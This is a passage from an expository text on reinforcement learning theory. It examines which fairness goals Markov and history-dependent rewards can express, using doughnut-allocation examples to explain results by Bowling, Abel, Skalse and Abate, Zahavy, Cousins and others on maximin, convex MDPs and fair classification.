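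That is a demanding condition for Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which Bradley and Stefánsson examine in detail. In her theory, a cautious person gives a chance of a good outcome less weight than its probability. If an even chance counts for only ½² = ¼, tossing a coin for the kidney has a combined value of ½ for the two patients, while giving it to Ann has a value of 1. A planner would need a strong dislike of inequality to toss the coin despite that loss.

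Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat a chance as itself good for a person, with decreasing marginal value, so raising someone's chance of a kidney from zero matters more than an equal rise from a high chance to certainty. If an even chance is worth 0.6 of a kidney, the coin toss produces a total of 1.2 for the two people, while giving the kidney to Ann produces 1. A planner who only adds up what is good for people will therefore toss the coin. The assumption has independent support because it also explains why many people prefer a bet with a known even chance to one whose chance could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

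Their theory still values a gamble by a probability-weighted sum, but each outcome's score may depend on the gamble that produced it. A kidney won at even odds can differ in value from a kidney received for certain, much as Dancy lets happiness differ in value between a virtuous life and a vicious one. In practice this comes close to Broome's re-description. The remaining disagreement is about where unfairness belongs. Broome includes what might have happened among the properties of an outcome, while Stefánsson treats it as a relation between outcomes. Stefánsson's *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (2015) had already developed a decision theory in which the value of what happens depends on what could have happened instead.

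If having a chance is good for people, it may be better for some than for others. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that a planner who wanted only the largest total might then give Ann and Ben unequal odds, even though both would benefit equally from the kidney. They suggest even odds as a default when the planner doesn't know how people differ, and note that giving bolder people better odds would encourage everyone to be less cautious.

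## Adding up steps in time, and what a step-by-step reward can express

In Epstein and Segal's theory, a hospital that has already tossed a coin for the kidney should keep to the result, because the losing patient has had a fair chance. So what the hospital should do next depends on what it has already done. A reinforcement learning agent maximises a sum of rewards over time. If each reward can depend on the whole history, such a sum can represent any preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If the rewards must be Markov, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which a preference for dividing two doughnuts fairly violates.

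### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories and over gambles between histories. If these satisfy the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and the designer can set the reward for taking step t after h to

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is h followed by t. Over a history with three steps, x, y and z, the rewards add up to

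[u(x) − u(∅)] + [u(xy) − u(x)] + [u(xyz) − u(xy)] = u(xyz) − u(∅)

where ∅ is the empty history. The utilities of the unfinished histories cancel, however many steps there are, and if the empty history has a utility of 0, only the utility of the whole history remains.

This only works if the agent loses reward when things get worse. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who stays motivated by trying to beat the previous day's time. Suppose she earns 10 points for cutting her time from 250 minutes to 240 and loses nothing for slipping back to 250. She can earn 30 points by slowing down and recovering three times, without getting any faster. If she loses 10 points each time she slips back, she gains nothing from the cycle. Abel and Ho draw on a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues, who showed that extra rewards of this kind may change which behaviour is best unless they take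 the form of differences.

History-dependent rewards require a lot of information as well as memory. With 24 doughnuts and three children, there are 3²⁴ possible histories, about 282 billion, and the designer may need to specify a separate utility for each. Often a much shorter record than the full history is enough. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest memory that a designer must add to the present state to evaluate history-dependent preferences step by step.

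The result also makes the reward hypothesis less informative than it sounds. History-dependent rewards can fit any utilities because each history can have its own reward, just as a full list of interaction terms has one for every combination of virtue and happiness. Bowling and colleagues say that the hypothesis holds trivially on this reading. The substantial question is therefore which goals a Markov reward can represent.

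### The condition for ignoring the past

The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different histories. Let X and Y be any two histories, or gambles over histories, and let t be a step that comes before either of them. The axiom requires that t multiply the difference in value between X and Y by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every X and Y:

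u(t·X) − u(t·Y) = γ(t) × [u(X) − u(Y)]

An axiom about preferences can't mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues rewrite this as a comparison of gambles. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns the coefficients into probabilities. Writing γ for γ(t) and ∼ for "is exactly as good as", the axiom is

1/(1+γ) (t·X) + γ/(1+γ) Y ∼ 1/(1+γ) (t·Y) + γ/(1+γ) X

When γ is 1, these are two fair coins. On heads, the first gives t followed by X, and on tails it gives Y. The second swaps X and Y. With either coin, t happens on heads, and X and Y are equally likely. Bowling and colleagues explain the axiom as indifference to which of the two histories t delays.

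They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and expected utility ranks gambles correctly. For three steps, this gives

u(xyz) = r(x) + γ(x)r(y) + γ(x)γ(y)r(z)

If γ is the same for every step, this is the usual discounted return. To derive the reward from the axioms, let Y be the empty history, which has utility 0. The axiom then gives u(t·X) − u(t) = γ(t)u(X), and defining r(t) as u(t) gives the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, subtracting u(t·Y) from u(t·X) cancels r(t) and leaves the axiom.

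Bowling and colleagues also describe how to find the rewards and discounts. The designer measures the utility of each single step, and of the same step taken twice, by finding gambles that are equally good. Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), the discount is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1, provided that t isn't worth 0. For example, if a step is worth 10 once and 19 twice, its discount is 0.9. This takes far less work than giving every history its own utility, because the work grows with the number of different steps rather than the number of histories.

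The fifth axiom is close to separability. In 2022 Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed a "memoryless" axiom, under which X is at least as good as Y exactly when t·X is at least as good as t·Y. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the first four axioms, the memoryless axiom is equivalent to the fifth if γ(t) may be any positive number. This is because two utility functions can differ only in their zero and unit if they rank all gambles the same way. So if t doesn't change the ranking of what follows, u(t·X) must be u(X) with its unit rescaled by γ(t) and its zero shifted by r(t).

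Because the axiom covers gambles, it excludes some goals that seem to have no memory. Suppose an agent earns money at each step and its designer values the square root of the total. More money is always better, so past earnings never affect the ranking of sure amounts. But they can affect the ranking of gambles. Suppose the agent can take 4 for certain or toss a coin for 0 or 9. If it has earned nothing so far, the sure amount is worth √4 = 2 and the coin toss is worth (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, so the sure amount is better. If it has already earned 16, the sure amount brings the value to √20 ≈ 4.47 and the coin toss brings it to (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5, so the coin toss is better. Because the better choice depends on past earnings, no Markov reward can represent this goal.

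Skalse and Abate show that this is typical. They find that with a fixed discount, a Markov reward can represent an increasing transformation of the return only if the transformation rescales the return, adds a constant, or both. There are exceptions if the discount may vary from step to step, as Bowling and colleagues allow. Suppose the goal is to maximise the expected value of 1 − 2^(−total). A step that earns x can then have a reward of 1 − 2^(−x) and a discount of 2^(−x). Earning 1 and then 2 gives ½ + ½ × ¾ = ⅞, which is 1 − 2^(−3). An agent with this goal is equally cautious about risk however much it has already earned.

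### Two doughnuts again

Let A be the history in which child A gets a single doughnut, and let B be the same for child B. For someone who cares only about fairness, A and B seem equally good. Now put the step of giving A a doughnut before each of them. The axiom requires

1/(1+γ) AA + γ/(1+γ) B ∼ 1/(1+γ) AB + γ/(1+γ) A

Since A and B are equally good, we can replace B with A on the left. Both gambles then have the same chance of A, which we can ignore by independence. This leaves AA ∼ AB, so giving both doughnuts to one child is exactly as good as sharing them, whatever the value of γ.

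Giving A and B different values doesn't help. Because γ can't be negative, ranking AB above AA requires B alone to be better than A alone, and ranking BA above BB requires the opposite. The original doughnut proof covered rewards with a constant discount, and the new argument also covers discounts that depend on who gets the first doughnut.

Writing out the two coins for γ = 1 shows what someone who cares about fairness could object to in the axiom:

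| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First coin | A gets two doughnuts | B gets one |
| Second coin | A and B get one each | A gets one |

With either coin, A gets one doughnut on average and B gets half of one. But with the first coin one child always gets everything, while with the second the children share equally half the time. Giving A a doughnut first does more than delay the next one, because it matters for fairness who gets the next one. This objection is like rejecting the first step of Harsanyi's argument out of concern for fairness ex post. Bowling and colleagues prove what a designer has to accept to use a Markov reward, but they don't claim that every reasonable goal satisfies the axiom.

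### Which sets of policies a reward can single out

Abel and colleagues had approached the subject from the side of behaviour. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for an agent, Bob, and must convey it through a Markov reward in a particular environment. They consider three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies, with all other policies unacceptable.
- A partial ordering of policies, which ranks some above others and may leave some pairs unranked.
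- A partial ordering of histories of a fixed length. Alice might want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach an intermediate point within twenty.

A reward realises a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return from the starting point and every other policy has a lower one. The main theorem is that, for each of the three kinds of task, some environments have a task of that kind that no Markov reward realises. Abel and Ho informally restate this as a stronger claim, that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. Taken literally, that is false, because in an environment with only one situation, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others realises any set Alice might choose.

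One example is a task with two situations and two actions, where the two acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each situation. Abel and colleagues compare it to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. If every policy reaches every situation, a policy is optimal exactly when it takes an optimal action in each one. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must therefore make both actions optimal in both situations, so the two policies that repeat an action are optimal too.

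A step-by-step reward also can't express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid when the agent knows only which cell it is in. There are four acceptable policies, one for each direction. If random slips can carry the agent into any cell, a reward that makes all four optimal also makes every direction optimal in every cell, so wandering about is optimal too. If the agent never slips, an agent that always goes right visits only one row. A policy that goes right in that row but would go up anywhere else then earns the same rewards, although it isn't acceptable.

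Bowling and colleagues treat these two kinds of failure differently. The XOR task violates their fifth axiom. Two policies that differ only in situations the agent never reaches, however, produce the same histories, and Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal gives no reason to prefer either one. This assumption seems right, because a designer who cares what the agent would do in an unvisited cell is probably worried that it might get there after all. The environment should then include that possibility.

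Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. If only BB is unacceptable, for example, a reward of 1 for each doughnut that goes to A meets this standard, with totals of 2 for AA, 1 for AB and BA, and 0 for BB. The stricter standard cannot be met here, because equal totals for AA, AB and BA would force BB to have the same total. If only the fair allocations, AB and BA, are acceptable, even the looser standard cannot be met, because their average total always equals that of AA and BB.

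### A program that finds the reward

Alice does not have to guess whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds one or reports that there is none, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often the agent can expect to be in each situation, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards multiplied by these frequencies, so it is linear in the unknown rewards.
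2. Do the same for the "fringe", which consists of the policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one action.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and every fringe policy to have a return at least ε lower.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, output the rewards. Otherwise no Markov reward realises the task.

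Checking the fringe is enough because a policy that isn't optimal can always be improved by changing its action in a single situation. Four situations and three actions give 81 policies, but only eight of them differ from any given policy in exactly one situation.

In the doughnut case, AB and BA are acceptable and AA and BB are the fringe. The total reward of AB and BA together always equals that of AA and BB together, so AA and BB can't both fall short of AB and BA by a positive ε, and the algorithm reports that there is no solution.

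The algorithm must be able to use any numbers as rewards. If Alice has to pick them from a finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every case efficiently. Some tasks remain out of reach even if she can choose the discount as well as the rewards. She also needs to know the environment. Abel and colleagues show that even when a task is realisable in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that realises it in all of them. The rewards in Bowling and colleagues' theorem don't have this problem, because they come from preferences over histories, and those preferences don't refer to the environment.

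To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting. By default, the environments had four situations, three actions and randomly chosen transitions. The researchers varied the number of situations, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no suitable reward. The looser standard was easier to meet. Most strikingly, fewer tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more.

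Counting pairs of policies may explain this result. Suppose every policy reaches every situation. If two optimal policies differ in two or more situations, mixing their actions produces other optimal policies, so two policies can be the only optimal ones only if they differ in a single situation. Of the 3,240 possible pairs among 81 policies, only 324, or one in ten, do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that inexpressible tasks aren't rare. It is weaker evidence about the tasks people actually want done, since people don't choose sets of policies at random. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on their choice of environments.

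When a suitable reward exists, an agent can learn from it. Abel and colleagues tested this on a small textbook grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. They counted two very cautious policies as acceptable. Over 50 runs, agents with a reward designed for this task quickly learned an acceptable policy. Agents with the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, ended up with policies close to the acceptable ones but not quite the same.

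### Making one policy optimal

These limits do not apply if the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal and that policy always takes the same action in the same situation. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy then earns the highest possible reward at every step, so no other policy can earn more.

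But the designer must already know the right policy, and the reward merely restates it. Bowling and colleagues similarly object to defining goals by policies because it leaves the agent very little to work out.

A reward of this kind can also be badly wrong about every other policy. Suppose 24 doughnuts go to three children, and the agent always knows how many it has handed out. The chosen policy gives one to the first child, one to the second, and one to the third, then repeats. The agent earns 1 for each doughnut that follows this rotation.

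| Policy | Doughnuts per child | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rotation | 8, 8, 8 | 24 |
| Follow it for 12 doughnuts, then give the rest to the first child | 16, 4, 4 | 16 |
| Give everything to the first child | 24, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Rotate, but start with the second child | 8, 8, 8 | 0 |

The best policy and the one in the bottom row are both perfectly fair. This ranking matters when training stops short of the best policy, which is why Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly. A program that had found the policy in the bottom row would earn more reward by switching to giving everything to the first child. Abel and colleagues similarly note that, in their grid, describing the task only as reaching the goal quickly doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

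### Work since 2023

Since Abel and colleagues (2021) and Bowling and colleagues (2023) published their theorems, some researchers have dropped one of the original four axioms. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) give up continuity, and the reward becomes a list of numbers that the agent compares in order of priority, such as safety first and speed second. This doesn't solve the doughnut problem, because they keep the memoryless axiom. Under that axiom, if AB is better than AA, then B alone must be better than A alone, and if BA is better than BB, then A alone must be better than B alone, so an agent can't hold both preferences. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) instead questions independence, arguing that some biological drives don't satisfy it.

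Other work keeps expected utility and adds a little information to the present step. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, let the agent see a "stock", which is a running total of what it has accumulated so far, adjusted for discounting. The designer chooses a function f and wants a high expected value of f(final total). Without discounting, the reward for a step that changes the stock from c to c′ is simply

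f(c′) − f(c)

This is the history-dependent reward with the running total in place of the full history. For the doughnuts, let the stock rise by 1 when A gets a doughnut and fall by 1 when B does, and let f(c) = −|c|. Sharing them earns −1 and then +1, a total of 0, while giving both to one child earns −1 twice, a total of −2. All four results are now ranked correctly because the stock records who got the first doughnut.

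With a discount γ below 1, the method requires f to satisfy

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

for some α between 0 and 1. In other words, shrinking every total by the factor γ must not change how the designer ranks gambles over totals. The reward becomes αf(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0), and α takes the place of γ as the agent's discount. Square roots satisfy the condition, with α = √γ, so the cautious goal that no Markov reward could represent becomes expressible in tasks with a fixed end. Ávila Pires and colleagues also tried a version of their approach on the video game Pong, where a single trained agent could aim for different final scores according to its starting stock.

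They prove that rewards based on a stock still can't express goals that violate the expected utility axioms. Suppose a designer considers a policy acceptable only if the final total is certain not to be negative. Then a policy with a 1% chance of a negative total is just as unacceptable as one with a 100% chance. This violates the independence axiom, because an acceptable gamble and an unacceptable one become equally unacceptable when each is mixed with the same bad outcome. So no designed reward can express this goal, even with a stock. But in tasks with a fixed end and no discounting, an agent can still pursue it by tracking the whole probability distribution of its returns, not just the average.

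Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences over policies to its meaning. Two reward functions can look different but express the same preferences, and some preferences can't be expressed by any reward function of a given kind. They rate several alternatives as more expressive than Markov rewards, including rewards ranked by priority and temporal logic, which can describe the order of events. Markov rewards are attractive because they are easy to compute with. An agent can find the best policy by dynamic programming, which works out the value of each situation from the values of those that may follow.

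The comparison also helps explain why designers add rewards together instead of combining behaviours. Abel and Ho describe a rat that knows one route to a large cheese and a small blue one, and another to the large cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones, but if it combines the goals and then plans a route, it can collect all three. Combining goals before planning works well when each goal has a value of its own, which is true of the cheeses but not of the two doughnuts.

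## Fairness in each person's expected result

Combining goals before planning is harder to justify when the goals belong to different people. Suppose every step gives each person a separate reward. Each policy then has a list of expected returns, one per person. A designer who cares about fairness can rank policies by this list, for example by maximin, which compares policies only by their lowest expected return. This is a kind of ex ante fairness.

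### When one reward can replace several

Skalse and Abate ask when a single Markov reward gives the same ranking of policies as a rule of this kind, in the same environment and with the same discount. They prove that if any Markov reward does, then a weighted sum of the individual streams does too:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

A Markov reward can represent a rule for ranking policies only if the rule is equivalent to maximising some weighted sum of expected returns, with constant weights. This theorem is a counterpart to Harsanyi's, with expected returns in place of utilities.

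The proof, like Abel and colleagues' algorithm, uses the fact that every expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two policies give everyone the same expected return, the designer's rule ranks them equally, so they must also have the same expected return under the single reward. Because these returns are all linear, the single return must be a weighted sum of the individual returns, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

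Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules. With two people, A and B, the results are as follows:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a Markov reward can still represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | By the lower of the two expected returns | The same person has the lower return, or ties for it, under every policy |
| Constraint | By A's expected return until it reaches a target, then by B's | Both streams rank policies the same way, no policy takes A above the target, or every policy takes A at least that far |
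| Strict priority | By A's expected return, with B's as a tie-breaker | One stream never distinguishes between policies, or the two rank them in the same or exactly opposite order |
| Counting targets | By how many people reach their own targets | The choice of policy never affects whether anyone reaches a target |

The exceptions are cases in which the streams do not conflict or their conflict does not matter. If A is worst off whatever the agent does, for example, maximin amounts to maximising A's stream. Skalse and Abate list only this exception for maximin, but another arises when everyone's stream ranks the policies in the same order. The lowest expected return then follows that order too, even if different people are worst off under different policies.

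### One choice, repeated

The simplest case with a conflict is a single choice that the agent makes repeatedly. Suppose it gives out one doughnut a day, to child A with probability p and otherwise to child B. Their expected numbers of doughnuts per day are p and 1 − p. Maximin scores this policy by the smaller of these, which is 0 if one child gets every doughnut and highest, at ½, when p is ½.

Now replace the two streams with a fixed reward of r_A for giving A the doughnut and r_B for giving it to B. The expected reward per day is

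p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B = r_B + p(r_A − r_B)

which is a straight line in p. If r_A is larger, the best policy is to give everything to A. If r_B is larger, the best policy is to give everything to B. If they are equal, every value of p is equally good. No fixed reward makes p = ½ the only best choice.

So a Markov reward fails here even if it only has to pick out the best policy. It can pick out a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, but the fair policy in this case has to randomise.

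Even a reward that depends on the whole history can't represent maximin over expected returns. Under one plan, a coin toss on the first day decides which child gets every doughnut. Each child can expect half of the doughnuts, so maximin ranks this plan above both giving everything to A and giving everything to B. But under any utility function over histories, the plan's expected utility is the average of the other two plans' expected utilities, which can't be higher than both. Maximin over expected returns therefore violates the independence axiom, as Diamond's preference for tossing a coin for the kidney does.

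*On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) uses the daily choice to show how much changes when an agent serves several people. Policy iteration, a standard planning method, finds the best action for today assuming the current policy applies from tomorrow onwards, and then adopts that action for every day. Suppose the current policy gives everything to A and the discount is 0.9. From tomorrow onwards, A can expect a total worth 9 today and B can expect nothing, so the best choice under maximin is to give today's doughnut to B. The method therefore switches to giving everything to B, then switches back in the next round for the same reason, and never settles.

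The fair odds also depend on what each person has already received. If A receives something worth 1 on the day before the doughnuts begin, A's expected total is 1 + 9p and B's is 9(1 − p). These are equal when p is 4/9. If A's early advantage is worth 9 or more, B should get every doughnut. Nobody can tell whether such an agent is fair from one day's choice, because its fairness depends on the probabilities it uses and what each person had at the start.

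Skalse and Abate suggest that a maximin agent may need to remember how much each person has received. But an agent that can randomise doesn't need this memory if the goal depends only on expected returns. Cousins and colleagues cite a lemma that, for any given starting point, some optimal policy ignores later history. Any plan that uses memory takes each action in each situation with some discounted frequency, and a policy without memory can match those frequencies by choosing at random in the right proportions. Memory is useful if the designer cares about what people actually receive, or if the agent can't randomise, because remembering lets it alternate between the children.

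### Raising the weight of whoever is behind

No fixed reward leads to the fair policy, but a designer can reach it by changing the reward during training. The method works because the smaller of two numbers, x and y, is the lowest value that wx + (1 − w)y can take when the weight w is between 0 and 1. The agent can therefore play a game against an opponent who chooses the weights. The agent tries to raise the weighted sum, and the opponent tries to lower it by shifting weight towards whoever is doing worse.

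Suppose a doughnut is worth 1 to child A and 2 to child B, who is hungrier. If A gets it with probability p, their expected results are p and 2(1 − p). Under maximin, the best choice is p = ⅔, which gives each child an expected result of ⅔. Now suppose the agent makes this choice repeatedly, starting with a weight of 0.5 on each child's result. After each round, A's weight becomes 0.5 plus a tenth of the amount by which A's total is behind B's, and B's weight is 1 minus A's. In each round, the agent chooses whatever earns the most under the current weights.

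| Round | Weight on A | Reward for choosing A | Reward for choosing B | Choice | Totals so far (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | B | 0, 2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | A | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | B | 1, 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A | 2, 4 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | A | 3, 4 |

Round 6 begins with a weight of 0.6, just as round 3 did, so the agent repeats B, A, A indefinitely. In the long run it chooses A two-thirds of the time, which is the maximin policy.

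In every round the agent maximised an additive reward, and its best policy was to give everything to one child. Yet the average of its policies across rounds approaches the fair policy. A sequence of additive rewards can therefore reach a goal, in this case maximin, that none of them represents.

The designer has to keep the average, because the last policy alone would be unfair. If the designer stopped after round 5 and kept only that round's policy, the agent would give everything to A. Keeping the ideal weights doesn't work either, because with a weight of ⅔ on A, both choices earn ⅔ and the agent is indifferent between all values of p.

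The weights also have to change gradually. Cousins and colleagues describe a case in which the agent can give 1 to A, give 1 to B, or compromise by giving ⅔ to each. If the designer always puts all the weight on the child who is behind, the agent never chooses the compromise, because it earns more by giving that child 1 than ⅔. It alternates between the children, and each gets ½ on average. If the weights change in small steps, A's weight eventually falls between ⅓ and ⅔, where the compromise earns more than either alternative. Both children then get the same amount, so the weights stop changing.

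A fixed reward with equal weights would also have led to the compromise in this case. But it would rank giving everything to A as highly as splitting the doughnuts evenly, since the weighted sum is ½ for both. So it leads to the best policy under maximin but doesn't represent maximin.

### Convex decision problems

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) generalises this method. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent's environment. An ordinary return is a weighted sum of the discounted frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each situation. In a convex MDP, the goal is instead to minimise a convex function of these frequencies. A function is convex if its value for a mixture of two policies is never higher than the average of its values for the two, weighted in the same proportions.

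Many goals have this form. A robot might imitate an expert by matching the expert's frequencies as closely as possible, or explore a building by spending its time as evenly as possible across the rooms. Maximin also has this form, because maximising the lowest expected return is the same as minimising its negative, which is a convex function.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some convex goals, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies. Any fixed reward has at least one best policy that never randomises, but with a goal such as exploring evenly, every best policy may have to randomise.

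Their remedy is again a game between the agent and an opponent who chooses its rewards. For example, let g be A's expected return minus B's, and suppose the designer wants g² to be as small as possible. Since (g − a)² is never negative,

g² ≥ 2ag − a²

for every number a, and the two sides are equal when a is g. So g² is the highest of a family of straight lines. For any fixed a, the agent can minimise 2ag − a² by maximising an ordinary reward, in which each unit for A counts −2a and each unit for B counts +2a. The opponent looks for the highest line by setting a to the average gap so far. If A is ahead by 3, each further unit for A costs the agent 6 and each unit for B earns it 6. The same approach works for other convex functions, because a continuous convex function is also the highest of a family of linear functions.

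The average of the agent's policies approaches the goal if both players have low regret, meaning that each does almost as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight would have done. With suitable learning methods, the error after K rounds is at most proportional to 1/√K, so halving that bound takes four times as many rounds.

Much the same method works for constraints. Suppose a doughnut is worth 1 to each child, and the agent should give B as many as possible while giving A at least 40%. The best policy has p = 0.4, which no fixed reward can single out. The designer can instead give the agent a reward of 1 for each doughnut that goes to B and an adjustable bonus for each one that goes to A. The bonus rises while A's share is below 40% and falls while it is above. The agent gives everything to B when the bonus is below 1 and everything to A when it is above 1, and over many rounds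 A's average share approaches 40%. Zahavy and colleagues extend their method to any number of convex constraints.

Averaging can fail for goals that are not convex. Suppose each child has a target of 60% of the doughnuts and the designer counts how many children reach their targets. One child reaches the target if p is 0.7 or 0.3, but neither does if p is 0.5, the average of those two policies. For such goals, the game still bounds how good the best policy can be, but the average it produces may be a poor policy.

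A designer who already knows how the environment works doesn't need repeated rounds. Cousins and colleagues show that if the welfare function is concave and doesn't change too steeply, a standard optimisation program can find how often the agent should take each action in each situation. The program must also keep these frequencies consistent with the environment's rules, so that the agent enters each situation as often as it acts there. In each situation, the best policy then chooses actions in proportion to their frequencies.

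An agent that doesn't already know its environment needs to explore it more thoroughly than usual. If the children's interests took turns guiding the exploration, the agent would probably never learn much about the ⅔ compromise, since neither child likes it best. Cousins and colleagues designed an agent that keeps exploring until it knows enough to produce a policy with nearly the highest possible welfare. They prove a limit on the number of exploratory steps, which holds even if people change the welfare function along the way. The guarantee covers maximin and Gini functions but not Nash welfare, which can change too steeply when someone has almost nothing.

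### Approval and error rates for groups

The same problem arises for programs that classify people, such as those that approve or reject loan applications. The usual measure of accuracy is additive, because every mistake adds the same amount to the total. But a lender may also want two groups to have similar approval rates. Researchers call the difference between those rates non-decomposable, because it isn't an average of separate scores for individual applicants.

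Suppose each group has ten applicants. If the lender approves six from group 1 and three from group 2, the approval rates differ by 0.3. Approving one more applicant from group 2 reduces the gap to 0.2. But if the lender approves only two from group 1, the same extra approval increases the gap from 0.1 to 0.2. Whether the extra approval reduces the gap depends on the other decisions, so no fixed score for that applicant can be right in both cases.

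However, the gap is additive if it keeps its sign. Each approval in group 1 adds 0.1 to the difference between the rates, and each approval in group 2 subtracts 0.1. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Alekh Agarwal and colleagues use this to train classifiers that make as few mistakes as possible while keeping such differences within a limit. If group 1 is too far ahead, the training program penalizes each approval in group 1 and rewards each approval in group 2. If group 2 is too far ahead, it does the reverse. Every applicant again has a separate score, so an ordinary learning method can solve each round of training. The final classifier chooses at random among the classifiers from different rounds.

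This method also works for some error rates, such as the rejection rate among applicants who would have repaid. The number who would have repaid doesn't depend on the lender's decisions, so each wrong rejection raises the rate by the same amount. The share of approved applicants who repay is harder to represent this way, because each approval also changes the denominator.

Randomising has a drawback here that it didn't have with the doughnuts. Two applicants with identical records may get different decisions, and an applicant who loses may reasonably ask why the decision was left to chance. Equalising rates between groups also doesn't ensure that individuals within a group are treated equally.

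### Looking for fair policies among weighted sums

So far the designer has had one welfare function in mind. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) want an agent to learn a set of policies, so that users can later choose one that suits their priorities. They measure fairness by a Gini function, which is the lowest weighted total over every possible way of assigning a fixed set of weights to people. The function is therefore concave and piecewise linear. With weights 2 and 1, for example, expected returns of (3, 1) give totals of 7 or 5, so the score is 5. Returns of (2, 3) give 7 or 8, so the score is 7 and this policy is fairer.

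Siddique and colleagues show that for welfare functions of this kind, some policy with the highest welfare is also optimal for a weighted sum of expected returns. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because it is a weaker claim. Skalse and Abate require one set of weights to rank all policies correctly, while Siddique and colleagues show only that, for suitable weights, the fairest policy is among those with the highest weighted sum.

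If an agent can randomise, it can produce any mixture of two achievable lists of expected returns, so the achievable lists form a convex set. The fairest list is on the outer edge of this set, and every point on that edge maximises some weighted sum of the returns, though many other points may tie with it. In the first doughnut example, the achievable lists lie on a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With equal weights, p = ½ is optimal, but so is every other value of p. Someone searching among the optima of weighted sums will therefore find the fair policy only if they include ties.

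The result also depends on being able to randomise. If an agent can't randomise and its only options give (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), then (0.4, 0.4) is best under maximin. But no weighted sum ranks it first. If the weights add up to 1, one person's weight is at least 0.5, so the option that gives that person 1 scores at least 0.5, while (0.4, 0.4) scores only 0.4. If the agent can toss a coin between the first two options, each person's expected result is 0.5, which is better for both than 0.4.

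Siddique and colleagues tested three learning methods. One chooses actions by the Gini score instead of a weighted sum. Another also keeps track of the rewards each person has already received, and the third adds random choice. They tried these in three simulated environments:

- A conservation problem with two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat. Fairness means keeping both populations at similar densities.
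- A five-by-five grid with gold, gems and less valuable stones, where the agent should collect a balanced mixture.
- An online shop with seven products, where the agent decides which one to advertise and should give none too much priority.

The researchers compared the new methods with three existing ones that learn sets of policies without aiming for fairness. Across five runs with different random seeds, the new methods had the highest average Gini scores in all three environments. In the conservation problem, the new methods also kept the two populations more balanced when given weights they hadn't trained on. The version with both memory and random choice generally scored best.

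The higher Gini scores are weak evidence that the new methods are better in general, because they were trained for that score and the existing methods were not. The new methods also lost little on other measures, which is more informative. Hypervolume, one of these measures, is larger when a set of policies offers better trade-offs. In the grid, the best new method scored 24.4 and the best existing method scored 17.5. In the online shop, the scores were 10.6 and 10.5, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Balanced results did not always mean high welfare. In the grid, two existing methods produced fairly even results but collected little of anything.

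These experiments don't directly test the result about weighted sums. Envelope, one of the three rival methods, searches for policies that are optimal under weighted sums. It still produced unbalanced populations for the weights the researchers tried, including equal ones. This is compatible with the result, because a fair policy may require different weights or be only one of several policies that are equally good under the same weights.

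### Whether a single number is enough

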